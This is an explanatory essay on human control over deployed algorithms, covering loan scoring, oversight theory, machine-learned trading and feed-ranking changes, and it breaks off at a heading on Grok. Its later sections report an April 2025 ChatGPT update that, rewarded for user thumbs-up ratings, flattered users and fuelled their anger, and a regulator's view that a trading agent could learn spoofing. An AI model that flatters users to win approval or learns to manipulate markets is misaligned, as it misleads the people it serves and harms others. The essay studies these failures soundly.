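# Whether people retain control over the algorithms they build and deploy

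## What does it mean to control an algorithm in use?

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer runs to produce a score, a ranking, a decision or an action. Banks use algorithms to decide who gets a loan, hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans, and video services use them to choose what plays next. AI agents, a newer kind, use tools to carry out tasks in several steps without a person specifying each one. People build all of these systems and can in principle change them or switch them off, but whether they keep control in practice depends a good deal on what "control" means. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared communities that formed around AI agents and found that all of them used the phrase "human control" but had no shared meaning for it. Where people were deploying agents, it meant limits on what an agent may do, while in more social communities it meant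 legitimacy, identity and accountability.

### Written rules and learned models

A hypothetical bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 and lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. The simplest way to calculate the score is to write rules, such as adding 20 points for a steady job and subtracting 15 for a missed payment. Anyone who reads the rules can see why an applicant scored 57, and can change the result by editing a rule.

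A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the rules of a learned model. For a lending model, someone gathers records of past loans, marks which borrowers repaid, and runs a procedure that searches for the weights that best predict repayment. That person chooses the records, the outcome to predict and the method. The rules result from those choices, and are often thousands of numbers with no obvious interpretation.

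A model can be accurate for a bad reason, and its makers may not know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, retell the case of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A loan model can rely on the same kind of coincidence. Suppose that in the bank's old records, borrowers who gave a landline number repaid more often, because a landline went with a settled address. The model therefore awards points for a landline. Then people give up their landlines, and applicants who would repay start scoring 57. This is drift, a fall in accuracy that happens because the world has changed since the model was built, even though nobody edited the model and nothing broke.

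### Where people can act, and who they are

People act on a system like this in four ways. They create it by choosing the data, target and method. Once it is running, they tune it, for example by moving the cut-off to 65 or refitting the model on newer loans. They monitor its outputs and what happens afterwards. They also override it by replacing its output in a particular case, as when someone lends to an applicant who scored 57.

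Bank supervisors divide the work in a similar way. According to the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for its examiners, a scoring company or the bank's own staff may develop a model, and each bank sets its cut-off score to suit its appetite for risk. The manual covers model development, validation, cut-off scores and overrides under separate headings. It is a better guide to who does what than to current rules, because the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, replaced the 2011 guidance. The same change withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

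Four roles matter. The builder designs and trains the model. The deployer, here the bank, puts it into use and sets the terms. The operator, here the loan officer, works with the output case by case. The end user is a member of the public, here the loan applicant.

| What can change | Who can change it | What that person would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The training data and the learned rules | Builder | Falling accuracy, if the bank sends back repayment records |
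| The cut-off of 60 | Deployer (head of lending) | More defaults or fewer loans, months later |
| A single decision | Operator (loan officer) | A score that clashes with the file on the desk |
| The whole system, by suspending or replacing it | Deployer (senior management) | Mostly what other people report |
| The facts in one application | End user (applicant) | A refusal, rarely the reason for it |

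If the model approves someone who cannot repay, the default turns up in the accounts. It is much harder to notice when the model refuses someone who would have repaid, because without a loan there is no record to contradict the score. The landline fault causes refusals of this kind, and the applicants who have the best evidence of it never see the rule.

### A definition of control

Control is the ability to make an algorithm's behaviour serve one's purposes. It requires being able to change the behaviour and knowing when to do so.

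People tend to forget that control requires knowledge as well as power. Suppose the model refuses 100 loan applicants in a week, 20 of whom would have repaid, and a loan officer overrides 20 of the refusals. If 16 of the 20 people she approves are good payers, she is steering the system. If only 4 are, she had the same power but did no better than she would have by choosing at random, since one in five of the refused applicants would have repaid.

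*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, under which someone is in control if they can choose goals and reliably reach them, provided the goals are realistic and would not have come about anyway. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts whose goals fit together. It does not require control of the algorithm itself. A bank could limit its losses by capping total lending without knowing why its model scores people as it does. By this definition, the bank controls its losses but not the model, which could still give an applicant a lower score for having no landline.

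Two of their points apply directly here. Control always belongs to someone, and it is always exercised at some level. The same bank can firmly control its default rate but have no control over who is refused a loan.

### What an overseer needs

Oversight is the assigned work of watching an algorithm and intervening when needed, but the person assigned may not be able to do it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) took the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argued that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

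One condition is causal power, meaning that some action open to the person must make a real difference to the system or its effects. A loan officer has it if her overrides take effect, but if they go into a queue nobody reads, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Another condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is going wrong and what would help. An officer who sees a score of 57 and a payslip has a little of this. She would have far more if the screen showed that the missing landline lowered the score by nine points.

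She also needs self-control, meaning she can settle on a course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, as it probably would by the ninetieth loan file of the day. Lastly, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she has to want to do the job properly. A bonus for every approved loan works against that. Paperwork can too, since people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they could justify changing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats this last condition as a matter of job design, on the grounds that motivating work makes the right intentions more likely.

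Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. That's reasonable, but it makes the list more useful for identifying a missing condition than for confirming that every condition is met.

A bank faces a more awkward problem because the conditions apply to one person at a time. The loan officer can lend to someone with no landline but cannot see the pattern across thousands of files. The builder's analyst could see that pattern but has no power to lend, so neither meets the conditions. The bank as a whole might still cope well, provided the officer's odd cases reach the analyst and the analyst's correction reaches the model.

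### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge control by looking at the whole arrangement of people and machines. They proposed two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons whose meaning they wanted to specify.

The first is tracking. The system has to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They borrow the test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which turns on what would happen if the facts were different. If ability to repay were the bank's only reason to lend, the test would come to this:

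- if an applicant could not repay, the score would be below 60;
- if an applicant could repay, the score would be 60 or more.

Both requirements have to hold across a wide range of circumstances, not only in the old data. Because such models deal in probabilities, somebody must decide how reliable is reliable enough. The landline model met the second requirement for past applicants but fails it for current ones. Tracking also requires that if the bank changed its mind, for example by deciding to take more risk on first-time borrowers, its lending would change to match.

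The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, and also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this fails with weapons, and the same failure can occur in lending. The builder's staff know that the model is weak on people with short credit histories, but they regard lending as the bank's responsibility. The head of lending accepts that she is responsible for lending, but thinks the model works for everyone. They are all conscientious, but none of them has both kinds of understanding that tracing requires.

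Neither condition specifies which people's reasons the system must track. The reasons may be the builder's or the legislator's and conflict with the operator's. They may also be bad. A commander who wants to carry out an unlawful attack, and knowingly uses a weapon that cannot follow the laws of war to do it, satisfies both conditions. By the same logic, a bank that wanted to shut out a poor district, and understood that its model did so, would be in control, though the people of the district would not be.

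Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that weighing reasons does not always identify one best action. Suppose the bank has money for one more loan and must choose between a safer borrower and one whose life the loan would change. If neither choice is rationally better, it is unclear what the score should track. This looks like a real problem in close calls, but much less of one in the landline case, where nobody had any reason to care about telephones.

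### A stop button and no idea when to press it

Suppose the bank has a night desk, where an employee can press a button to suspend all automated lending at any moment. The button works, and she is alert and wants to do well. Her screen shows how many applications are coming in and whether the servers are up, but the landline fault affects neither.

She meets three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions but lacks epistemic access, so her oversight is not effective. Pressing the button at random would not make it effective. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree. They reject mere presence "in the loop" as a test of control, and give the example of someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on.

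But the two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the bank. Tracing requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, so an analyst upstairs could satisfy it. If someone had already fixed the landline fault, tracking could be satisfied too, and the bank's lending could be under meaningful human control even if the night desk contributed nothing. It would be a mistake to conclude from one helpless operator that nobody has control, or from a well-run system that its operator does.

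### In the loop, on the loop

A person in the loop approves each decision, while a person on the loop watches and steps in only in exceptional cases. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the difference more precisely by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision takes effect without her, she is in the loop and works as a gate. If decisions take effect by default but she can stop or change them, she is on the loop and works as a switch. For example, a loan officer who must sign every loan is a gate, but she becomes a switch if she has an hour to object before approvals go out automatically.

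Baum and Laux set a fairly low standard for having a human in the loop. Any mandatory sign-off counts, however routine, so an officer who signs 200 scores a day without opening a file is fully in the loop. She may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Militaries have often required only that an operator be in the "kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* calls that requirement too loose because such operators have limited knowledge and little time, and the way a system presents information can bias them.

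People on the loop can also work at different times. Some watch live, others read the logs every week and adjust the system for future cases, and others set limits in advance and revise them as results come in. The cut-off of 60 is a limit set in advance, as long as the bank can revise it. A person can therefore have control over decisions that she could never interrupt. In Baum and Laux's example, a car's emergency braking is too quick for anyone to correct, but someone can adjust its trigger distance beforehand.

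### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs before harm occurs. In the systemic layer, people review many cases and retrain or redesign the system, or change the workflow around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce regulations and contracts.

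The bank's loan officer works in real time. She sees a good payslip next to a score of 57 and overrides the score. That helps one applicant, but unless she reports it, the next applicant without a landline also gets a 57. An analyst in the systemic layer could find the cause and refit the model, and a compliance officer with many complaints could force the bank to do so. Gaube and colleagues stress that the layers have to pass information to one another, and the fix here depends on it.

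They also say that monitoring requires the relevant information to be available and someone to detect it and interpret it correctly. The information needed to spot the landline fault is not available, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. The bank could create one by lending to a small random sample of people who scored below 60 and waiting to see who repays. Some of them would default, so the bank would lose money getting the information it needs for control.

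### Authority, responsibility and the feeling of control

Formal authority is permission to act. Gaube and colleagues treat it as one part of the ability to intervene, along with skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with others. An officer can have written permission to override any score but lack all the other parts. Someone can also intervene without authority, as an engineer with database access can by changing every score in the bank.

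Similarly, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns of a "real risk" that oversight becomes formal compliance instead of substantive control.

Responsibility is harder to separate, because Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control *is* morally responsible. A bank therefore cannot make its night desk morally responsible by writing it into a job description, and can only arrange for someone to take the blame. Gaube and colleagues say that people who are given responsibility without the means to prevent harm provide an illusion of control. Kozlovski distinguishes being accountable, which means being a fair target for blame, from being answerable, which means being the one who can explain the decision. His example is a hiring executive who rejects a candidate because a biased system recommended it. A loan officer who signs a refusal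 she cannot explain is in a similar position.

Chin and colleagues cite the psychologist Skinner, who in 1996 distinguished objective control from subjective control, the feeling of being in control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had a choice. Their feelings moved in the same direction as their actual control, but this need not always happen, since a secretly disconnected button can feel just like one that works. A survey in which officers report feeling in charge is therefore evidence about their feelings, but little evidence of whether they control the loans.

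### Keeping, losing and shifting control

People keep control of an algorithm when they can change what it does, would find out in time that it needs changing, and see the change take effect. One person can have this control, or a group whose members pass on what they know. A count of overrides or signatures cannot establish that people have control. Better evidence would show that people's interventions target errors more often than random interventions would, or that a fault someone noticed in individual cases led to a repair of the system.

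People lose control when one of these elements is lost and nobody replaces it. They may lose power if the only engineer who could refit the model leaves. They may lose knowledge, even while the system's controls still work, if the bank stops keeping repayment records or its officers stop reading files. They can keep the formal right to override through all of this. As Chin and colleagues point out, people can also lose control without anything else gaining it.

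Control shifts when someone else ends up with both the power and the knowledge. Suppose the builder starts to host the model, collects repayment data from forty banks, and adjusts the weights overnight. The bank has then lost control of its scores to the builder. Control can also shift within the bank, if head office takes the right to override away from the branches and reviews the disputed cases itself. Loan officers would call that a loss, but the head of lending would not. If head office takes that right and never looks at a file, however, it has the power while the branches still have the knowledge. Unless the two communicate, the bank as a whole has lost control, even though it still has people with the power and people with the knowledge.

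## Do builders know what their algorithms will do?

An algorithm's builder should find it easier to control than anyone else does. The loan officer never saw inside the scoring model, but its builder chose the data and the target and could refit it at will. Automated trading is a good test of how much that advantage helps, because a trading firm often builds, deploys and operates its own programs. It trades its own money with them and can stop them at any time. If its staff cannot foresee what the programs will do, they cannot blame a supplier for withholding information.

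### Written strategies and learned ones

In older automated trading, a trader has an idea about the market and programmers turn it into code. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023), a report by the Dutch market regulator, the AFM, gives an example of how small the step from this to a learned strategy can look. A program has one instruction, which is to send a buy order if the price will be higher in a second. In one version, experienced traders agree on a rule for forecasting the price, such as that a price that has risen more than 1% in ten seconds will keep rising. In another, the firm fits a statistical model with a thousand inputs to past data and uses its forecast instead. The buy instruction is the same in both versions, but nobody could list the reasons for the second version's purchases.

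In 2022 the regulator surveyed a selection of Dutch high-frequency trading firms to find out what their algorithms contained, and then interviewed the firms' specialists. It had to word its questions carefully, because a firm might say that it didn't use machine learning in its trading, but then say yes when asked whether any learned model supplied a price or a volatility figure to its trading programs.

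Among these firms, 80 to 100% of the algorithms trading shares and futures had a learned component. The models ranged from simple regressions to neural networks and often had hundreds or thousands of inputs, mostly from the order book, an exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell. Firms updated the weights regularly. But people had written the steps that followed the forecast, and the programs could do little except send, amend or cancel orders. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that score best on an objective such as profit, though most thought it might become promising. The AFM did not say how many firms took part, and warned that they did not represent high-frequency trading in general and that its findings could soon be out of date.

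*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) studies Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that has relied entirely on machine learning since 2014. The learning system produces trading strategies from the data it receives, so traders do not think them up for programmers to code.

| Kind of program | Source of the forecast | Source of the action | What the builder can read in advance |
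|---|---|---|---|
| Written strategy | Rules that people wrote | Rules that people wrote | The whole strategy |
| Learned forecast with written actions, usual in the AFM's sample | Weights fitted to data | Rules that people wrote | The possible actions, but rarely the reasons for a forecast |
| Learned strategy, as at Tyler Capital | Weights fitted to data | A strategy the system derived from data | The learning procedure and the limits around the system |

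### Knowledge risk and the principal-agent problem

*Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, by the sociologist Christian Borch (2022), draws on 213 interviews with people involved in automated trading and compares strategies written by people with strategies learned by machines.

Borch uses "knowledge risk" for the harm that can come from using, or lacking, certain kinds of knowledge. Suppose a trader writes a program that profits because pension funds buy and sell at the end of each month. Her theory may be wrong, which is one knowledge risk, but she knows what the theory is. If the funds change their calendar, she knows that the program's strategy no longer fits before it loses any money. Now suppose a learned model has found the same pattern among a thousand inputs. The firm knows the model made money but may not know that pension funds were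 the reason. Borch found that certain learned systems changed knowledge risks in this direction, particularly when market conditions shift dramatically, and that firms lacked insight into how and why the systems produced their trading rules.

The other concept, the principal-agent problem, comes from economics. A principal delegates decisions to an agent, whose goals may differ and who usually knows things the principal doesn't. Borch illustrates it for a general audience in ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* with the case of Nick Leeson, the trader whose unauthorised speculation brought down Barings bank in 1995. Leeson stood to gain bonuses while the bank bore the risk. The usual remedies are contracts, better incentives and instructions precise enough that the principal can spot a breach.

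When people write the trading strategies themselves, problems of control still arise between people, because the teams who write the programs have their own interests and the programs do not. Firms often make these teams compete with each other, and managers then struggle to keep track of what each team is building. One team's algorithm may even trade against another's, which can lose money and break the law.

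Borch argues that firms using learned strategies delegate to software as well as to people, and that the usual remedies, such as contracts and bonuses, cannot change what a neural network does. A learned system could find a profitable strategy that is unethical or illegal and that nobody at the firm intended.

The comparison with Leeson is useful up to a point. Leeson knew what he was doing and hid it, so the bank could have learned what it needed from an honest conversation with him. With a learned model, nothing is deliberately hidden, and there may be no one to ask. The "goal conflict" is also different, because it is a gap between what the builder wanted and what she managed to specify. Both differences make the problem look more like one of engineering than of loyalty. Borch reaches roughly the same conclusion and wants data science to take over from psychology.

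In his book *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), Borch describes systems that generate their own strategies as "trading automatons", semi-independent and increasingly opaque even to their designers. He asks how to understand economic action once human judgement is no longer at its centre. The book draws on more than a decade of fieldwork and over 200 interviews, according to a University of Copenhagen notice, also titled *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026). The term "automaton" suits Tyler Capital's system better than the programs the Dutch regulator found, in which people had still written every action.

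Sources differ on how common learned algorithms are in trading. Borch writes in a popular article that they dominate the financial markets, whereas Min and Borch say that most algorithms used by brokers and trading firms still carried out instructions defined by humans. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a learned algorithm. A program that learns to make a forecast but acts on it by rules people wrote could be classified either way.

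### Firms that prefer not to know

Some of the ignorance in trading firms has nothing to do with machine learning. Lange (2016), in *Organizational Ignorance*, observed five high-frequency trading firms for between a few hours and six weeks each, and drew on 82 interviews with traders and others in the industry. Traders kept answering her questions with "That I don't know". She suspected they were hiding something, until a lawyer who worked for such firms told her they might really not know.

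The fastest trading firms mostly split the work so that no one sees a whole strategy. A trader expresses an idea as a formula, and developers, who may work for several traders, each code a piece of it. Another team sets price limits and the losses at which trading must stop. One trader said that if he looked inside the system he had ordered, he would not know what he was looking at. A partner in a company that ran the technology for such firms said that in some cases even the head of trading did not know what an algorithm was doing.

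The firms divide the work this way because they fear theft. Fast strategies need short, simple code, which a departing employee could easily use at a rival. The heads of trading whom Lange interviewed mostly thought non-compete contracts worthless, since by the time a firm can prove a theft, someone else is already trading on the code. Dividing the work also lets managers see who wrote which part if something goes wrong. But a trader compared working this way to doing a jigsaw without the picture, and interviewees complained that colleagues could not learn from one another. Firms with strategies too complicated to steal easily sometimes let the whole team see everything.

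Lange assembled her account from several firms to protect people's identities, and did not try to generalise from it. She also saw that some of the ignorance was feigned. One trader switched off the screen that displayed his code before letting her watch him work, because he did not want colleagues to see him showing it to her. On a later evening, after everyone else had left, he explained in great detail how he had built the system.

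A firm like this could regain the knowledge it has given up if it let its staff read each other's code, but this would do little for a firm whose model nobody can explain.

### Traders who train themselves not to interfere

Traders also hold back from using control they already have. A standard argument for trading by algorithm is that it removes the emotions that make people trade badly, and a trader who steps in out of fear brings those emotions back. In *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* (2017), Borch and Lange used interviews, observation and how-to books for high-frequency traders to describe the industry's ideal trader. They found traders using self-discipline techniques to curb their emotional attachment so that it doesn't interfere with the algorithms.

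Builders who don't know what an algorithm will do may still control it. A trader, for example, can rely on limits she set in advance, as long as she can recognise the situation she set them for. Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra (2012) interviewed fourteen senior executives in late 2011 for *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* and concluded that firms stopped an algorithm when the market no longer fitted its model or data arrived late.

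That rule is sensible for a written strategy, whose author can say what it assumes. It is much harder to apply to a program with a thousand fitted weights, because nobody has a list of its assumptions to check against the market. Traders then have to rely mainly on the program's results to judge whether it suits the market, so they may discover a mismatch only after it has started losing money. These studies show that traders value restraint, but not that restraint improves their results.

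### How a builder can know the code and still be surprised

Suppose a builder has read all the code and weights of a learned trading program. Her trouble may begin with the goal. The firm wants lawful profit next month, but no procedure can fit a model to that, so she has to use a measurable proxy. She chooses accuracy, meaning how often the model correctly predicts whether a price will rise or fall.

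A procedure that selects trading models for accuracy can pick one that loses money, even when the code has no faults. For example, one model is right in nine trades out of ten, but it gains 1 cent when it is right and loses 12 cents when it is wrong, so it loses 3 cents over the ten trades. Another is right in only six out of ten, but it gains or loses 2 cents each time, so it makes 4 cents.

A builder could train a trading program to maximize profit, but profit doesn't account for the law. The AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, considers it likely that a reinforcement-learning program would learn to manipulate the market if other programs were open to manipulation and exploiting them was profitable. It might learn spoofing, for example, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about demand. The regulator cites a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta in which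 an algorithm found manipulation to be the best strategy, although its builder had not intended this. The simulation used an artificial market, and a program that only forecasts prices and then follows written instructions has much less room to learn manipulation.

Even a perfect proxy may not determine which model the builder gets, because several models can fit the same data equally well but behave differently in use. Alexander D'Amour and co-authors called this underspecification. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, East and West, and both always had the same surplus of buy orders during the training period. One model forecasts the price move as twice the surplus on East, another as twice the surplus on West, and a third as the sum of the two. When both surpluses are 3, all three models forecast 6, and no test on data from that period can tell them apart.

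Then someone floods East with fake buy orders, so the surplus is 5 there and 0 on West. The models' forecasts are now 10, 0 and 5. If the program buys whenever the forecast exceeds 4, the fake orders would trigger a purchase with the first and third models but not the second. Which model the firm has may depend on something as trivial as the random numbers used to start the fitting.

Practitioners are more used to worrying about overfitting, a related fault in which a model treats noise in its training data as a pattern. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews, 45 of them with people who worked with machine learning. Twelve of those 45 discussed overfitting. Builders can usually catch it by testing the model on data held back from training and seeing whether it does much worse. That check does not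 catch underspecification, since all of the models in the example would pass.

Builders may also be surprised by the effects of their own changes to a model. D. Sculley and co-authors described this problem as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a model forecasts a price move as twice the recent trend plus the order-book imbalance, and the firm drops the imbalance data because they are expensive. In the old data, imbalance tended to rise by half a unit whenever the trend rose by one, so refitting the model without imbalance raises the trend's weight from 2 to 2.5.

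For a share with a trend of 2 and an imbalance of 0, dropping the imbalance input raises the forecast from 4 to 5, even though that input contributed nothing to the old forecast. A program that buys above 4.5 will now buy this share, although the firm only meant to save money on data.

A builder can work out on paper what an algorithm with two inputs will do, but not what one with a thousand will do when many of those inputs are combinations of others. She also needs a new prediction each time the weights are updated. The AFM asks when an updated algorithm becomes a new one, since it is likely to act differently after retraining. It also observes that it may be difficult or even impossible to know how a learned trading algorithm will trade before running it.

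Min and Borch point out that even algorithms following human instructions often interact in ways nobody predicted. Their main example is the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when US markets lost $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour. According to the official account, one fund's program was carrying out a very large sale of futures, and other programs treated the selling as a sign of further falls and sold too. A builder could have understood her own program perfectly and still not have foreseen the crash.

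### The case that builders are in control anyway

Practitioners reasonably reply that controlling a program does not require foreseeing each trade. Firms told the AFM that any trading algorithm should be judged by its orders, cancellations and trades, regardless of how it arrived at them. Most were not very concerned that their models were hard to explain.

There is a strong case that builders know what their algorithms will do. They choose the data and what the model predicts. They also write the list of actions, so even if a trading model is wildly wrong about a price, the program can only send, amend or cancel an order. They decide when it runs and how much it may risk. If a program can only buy, and may hold at most 1,000 shares bought at €20 each, the builder knows without looking at the model's weights that it cannot lose more than €20,000 on those shares.

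She can also learn how an algorithm behaves by watching it, which is how programmers check ordinary software that is too long to reason through. The firms that Min and Borch interviewed routinely tested new strategies on past market data (backtesting), then gradually increased the money behind them so that early mistakes would be cheap. Tyler Capital also had procedures to keep faulty data out of the learning process and to prevent its system from manipulating markets. In a 2020 passage that the AFM quotes, Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey similarly suggested that supervisors could look less at how a model reaches its predictions and more at how it behaves.

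Builders and their managers can also decide not to use a model. An analyst at a large UK hedge fund told Hansen and Borch about the best model his team had ever made, which had done well in backtests covering ten years. Senior management refused to trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. Many traders in the study were similarly reluctant to put money on strategies they could not understand, and one analyst expected simple regression models to survive for that reason. A smaller number of firms had committed fully to complex models.

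The hedge fund's story is good evidence for both sides. The team did not understand the model it had built, but the firm kept control by not using it, and gave up whatever the model would have earned. A firm that does use such a model has to rely on its tests and limits.

### How far tests and limits reach

A test shows only how a program behaves under the conditions tested. Suppose a certain kind of market upheaval occurs on average once every ten years and is equally likely on each of the roughly 2,500 trading days in a decade. The chance that a ten-year backtest contains none is (1 − 1/2,500)^2,500, or about 37%. Builders can also test against invented upheavals, but they may not think of the kinds that later occur.

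Simply replaying historical data also cannot show how other traders would have responded to a new program, because they never saw its orders. The AFM therefore wants test environments realistic enough to include the effects on other algorithms. Firms told the regulator that their surveillance would catch unintended trading and let them act on it immediately. The regulator replied that they must still make sure beforehand that an algorithm behaves as intended.

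Limits are more dependable, but they cover less. With the €20,000 cap, the firm knows how much it can lose, but not whether a rival is manipulating its program. The AFM notes that order-book imbalance may enter a model through ten different combinations of inputs, so fake orders could mislead the program for longer before anyone noticed. Borch writes in his ScienceNordic article that when even the developers cannot work out why a deep neural network invests as it does, they will find it difficult to define the right limits.

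He also claims that satisfactory regulation will be possible only once someone can explain such networks completely. The interviews support only the weaker claim that people who build complex models often cannot explain particular predictions. Interviewees also describe firms capping, testing and rejecting such models without a full explanation. The interviews cannot show how often algorithms surprise their builders, because interviewees choose what to recall and disclose. The papers are also not independent of one another, since the 182 and 189 interviews come from the same research team over the same three years, and the 213 probably include most of them.

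The study of Tyler Capital comes closest to a direct check of what builders know. Researchers visited the firm three times, interviewed 18 of its people and read its internal incident reports. The firm let them publish its name, perhaps because it hoped to set an industry standard for managing risk, so it may have had reason to present itself well. It still told them about incidents that had occurred despite its precautions, and Min and Borch concluded that its procedures might not fully anticipate a disaster. A builder this careful can know a good deal about what her algorithm can do and how it usually performs. She knows least about how it will behave in conditions that she did not anticipate and the training data did not cover, which are also the conditions in which she is most likely to need to step in.

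## What happens when builders adjust a system that people already use?

Builders usually change a system once it is running, to fix faults or keep up with new data, and each change can produce behaviour they haven't seen before. Unlike someone launching a new system, they can compare the new version with the old one and usually restore the old one.

### Ways to adjust a system

Builders can move a threshold, such as the bank's cut-off score, or retrain a model on newer data. They can also change the weights in a ranking formula, such as the points a post in a social media feed earns for each comment or share.

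Builders can adjust the language models behind chatbots in two more ways. They can train a model further by reinforcement learning, choosing which reward signals score its answers and how much each one counts. They can also edit its system prompt, the written instructions it receives with each user's message. Editing a prompt requires no training, so it is fast and cheap.

### What tests before release can miss

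In an offline test, such as a trading firm's backtest, builders run the new version on stored cases. The bank can replay last year's loans with a cut-off of 65 instead of 60, then count the defaults it would have avoided and the good payers it would have refused. It cannot test a cut-off of 55 this way, because it has few repayment records for people who scored between 55 and 59. For a chatbot, builders collect questions and grade the answers, but this finds only the faults somebody thought to look for. A retrained model can pass every offline test and still behave differently from the old one, as the share-price models in the last section did.

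In an A/B test, builders give the new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with everyone else. Because the assignment is random, a difference in clicks is good evidence of the new version's effect on clicks. It is weak evidence of effects the builders didn't measure or that take longer than the test to appear.

Small A/B tests also don't show how other people will adapt to a change. Publishers have a strong incentive to rewrite their headlines for a formula that ranks all of their readers' feeds, but little incentive while a test applies it to only 1% of them.

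### Facebook's 2018 feed weights

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which he said would be better for users. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in the *Wall Street Journal*, used internal documents to show that the company was also worried about a decline in comments and other engagement.

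Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" with a points system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Before multipliers for how close people were, a family photo with 100 likes and two significant comments would earn 160 points. A post that started an argument might get only 20 likes, but ten significant comments would bring its total to 320.

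Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed much of what the company wanted. Time on the platform fell, as it had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But that summer, many users told Facebook's survey researchers that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained by email that the formula rewarded divisive posts. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

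Some of these people had interests at stake. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a political party may prefer to blame Facebook for the party's own attacks. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. But Facebook's data scientists also concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices louder, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

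Facebook took more than two years to make a partial correction. In spring 2020 it gave less weight to predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, but mainly for civic and health content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it meaningfully reduced the interactions the company was trying to increase. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave comments and shares less weight for political content.

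By then, Facebook had long known about the problem and had a partial remedy that worked in early tests. The staff who wanted a less angry feed lacked the authority to change it. Zuckerberg had that authority, but he also wanted engagement. The formula served one of his goals at the expense of another, so he had much more control over it than they did.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fullest account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), comes from OpenAI itself.

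OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together led the model to flatter users. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the frank answer. If users' ratings make up 40% of the reward, the frank answer scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8 and the flattering one scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2, so training now favours the flattering answer.

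The update did well in most of OpenAI's offline tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new signal had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so the A/B test was a poor check on that signal. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company chose to launch because users had responded well.

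OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

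### Grok's instructions

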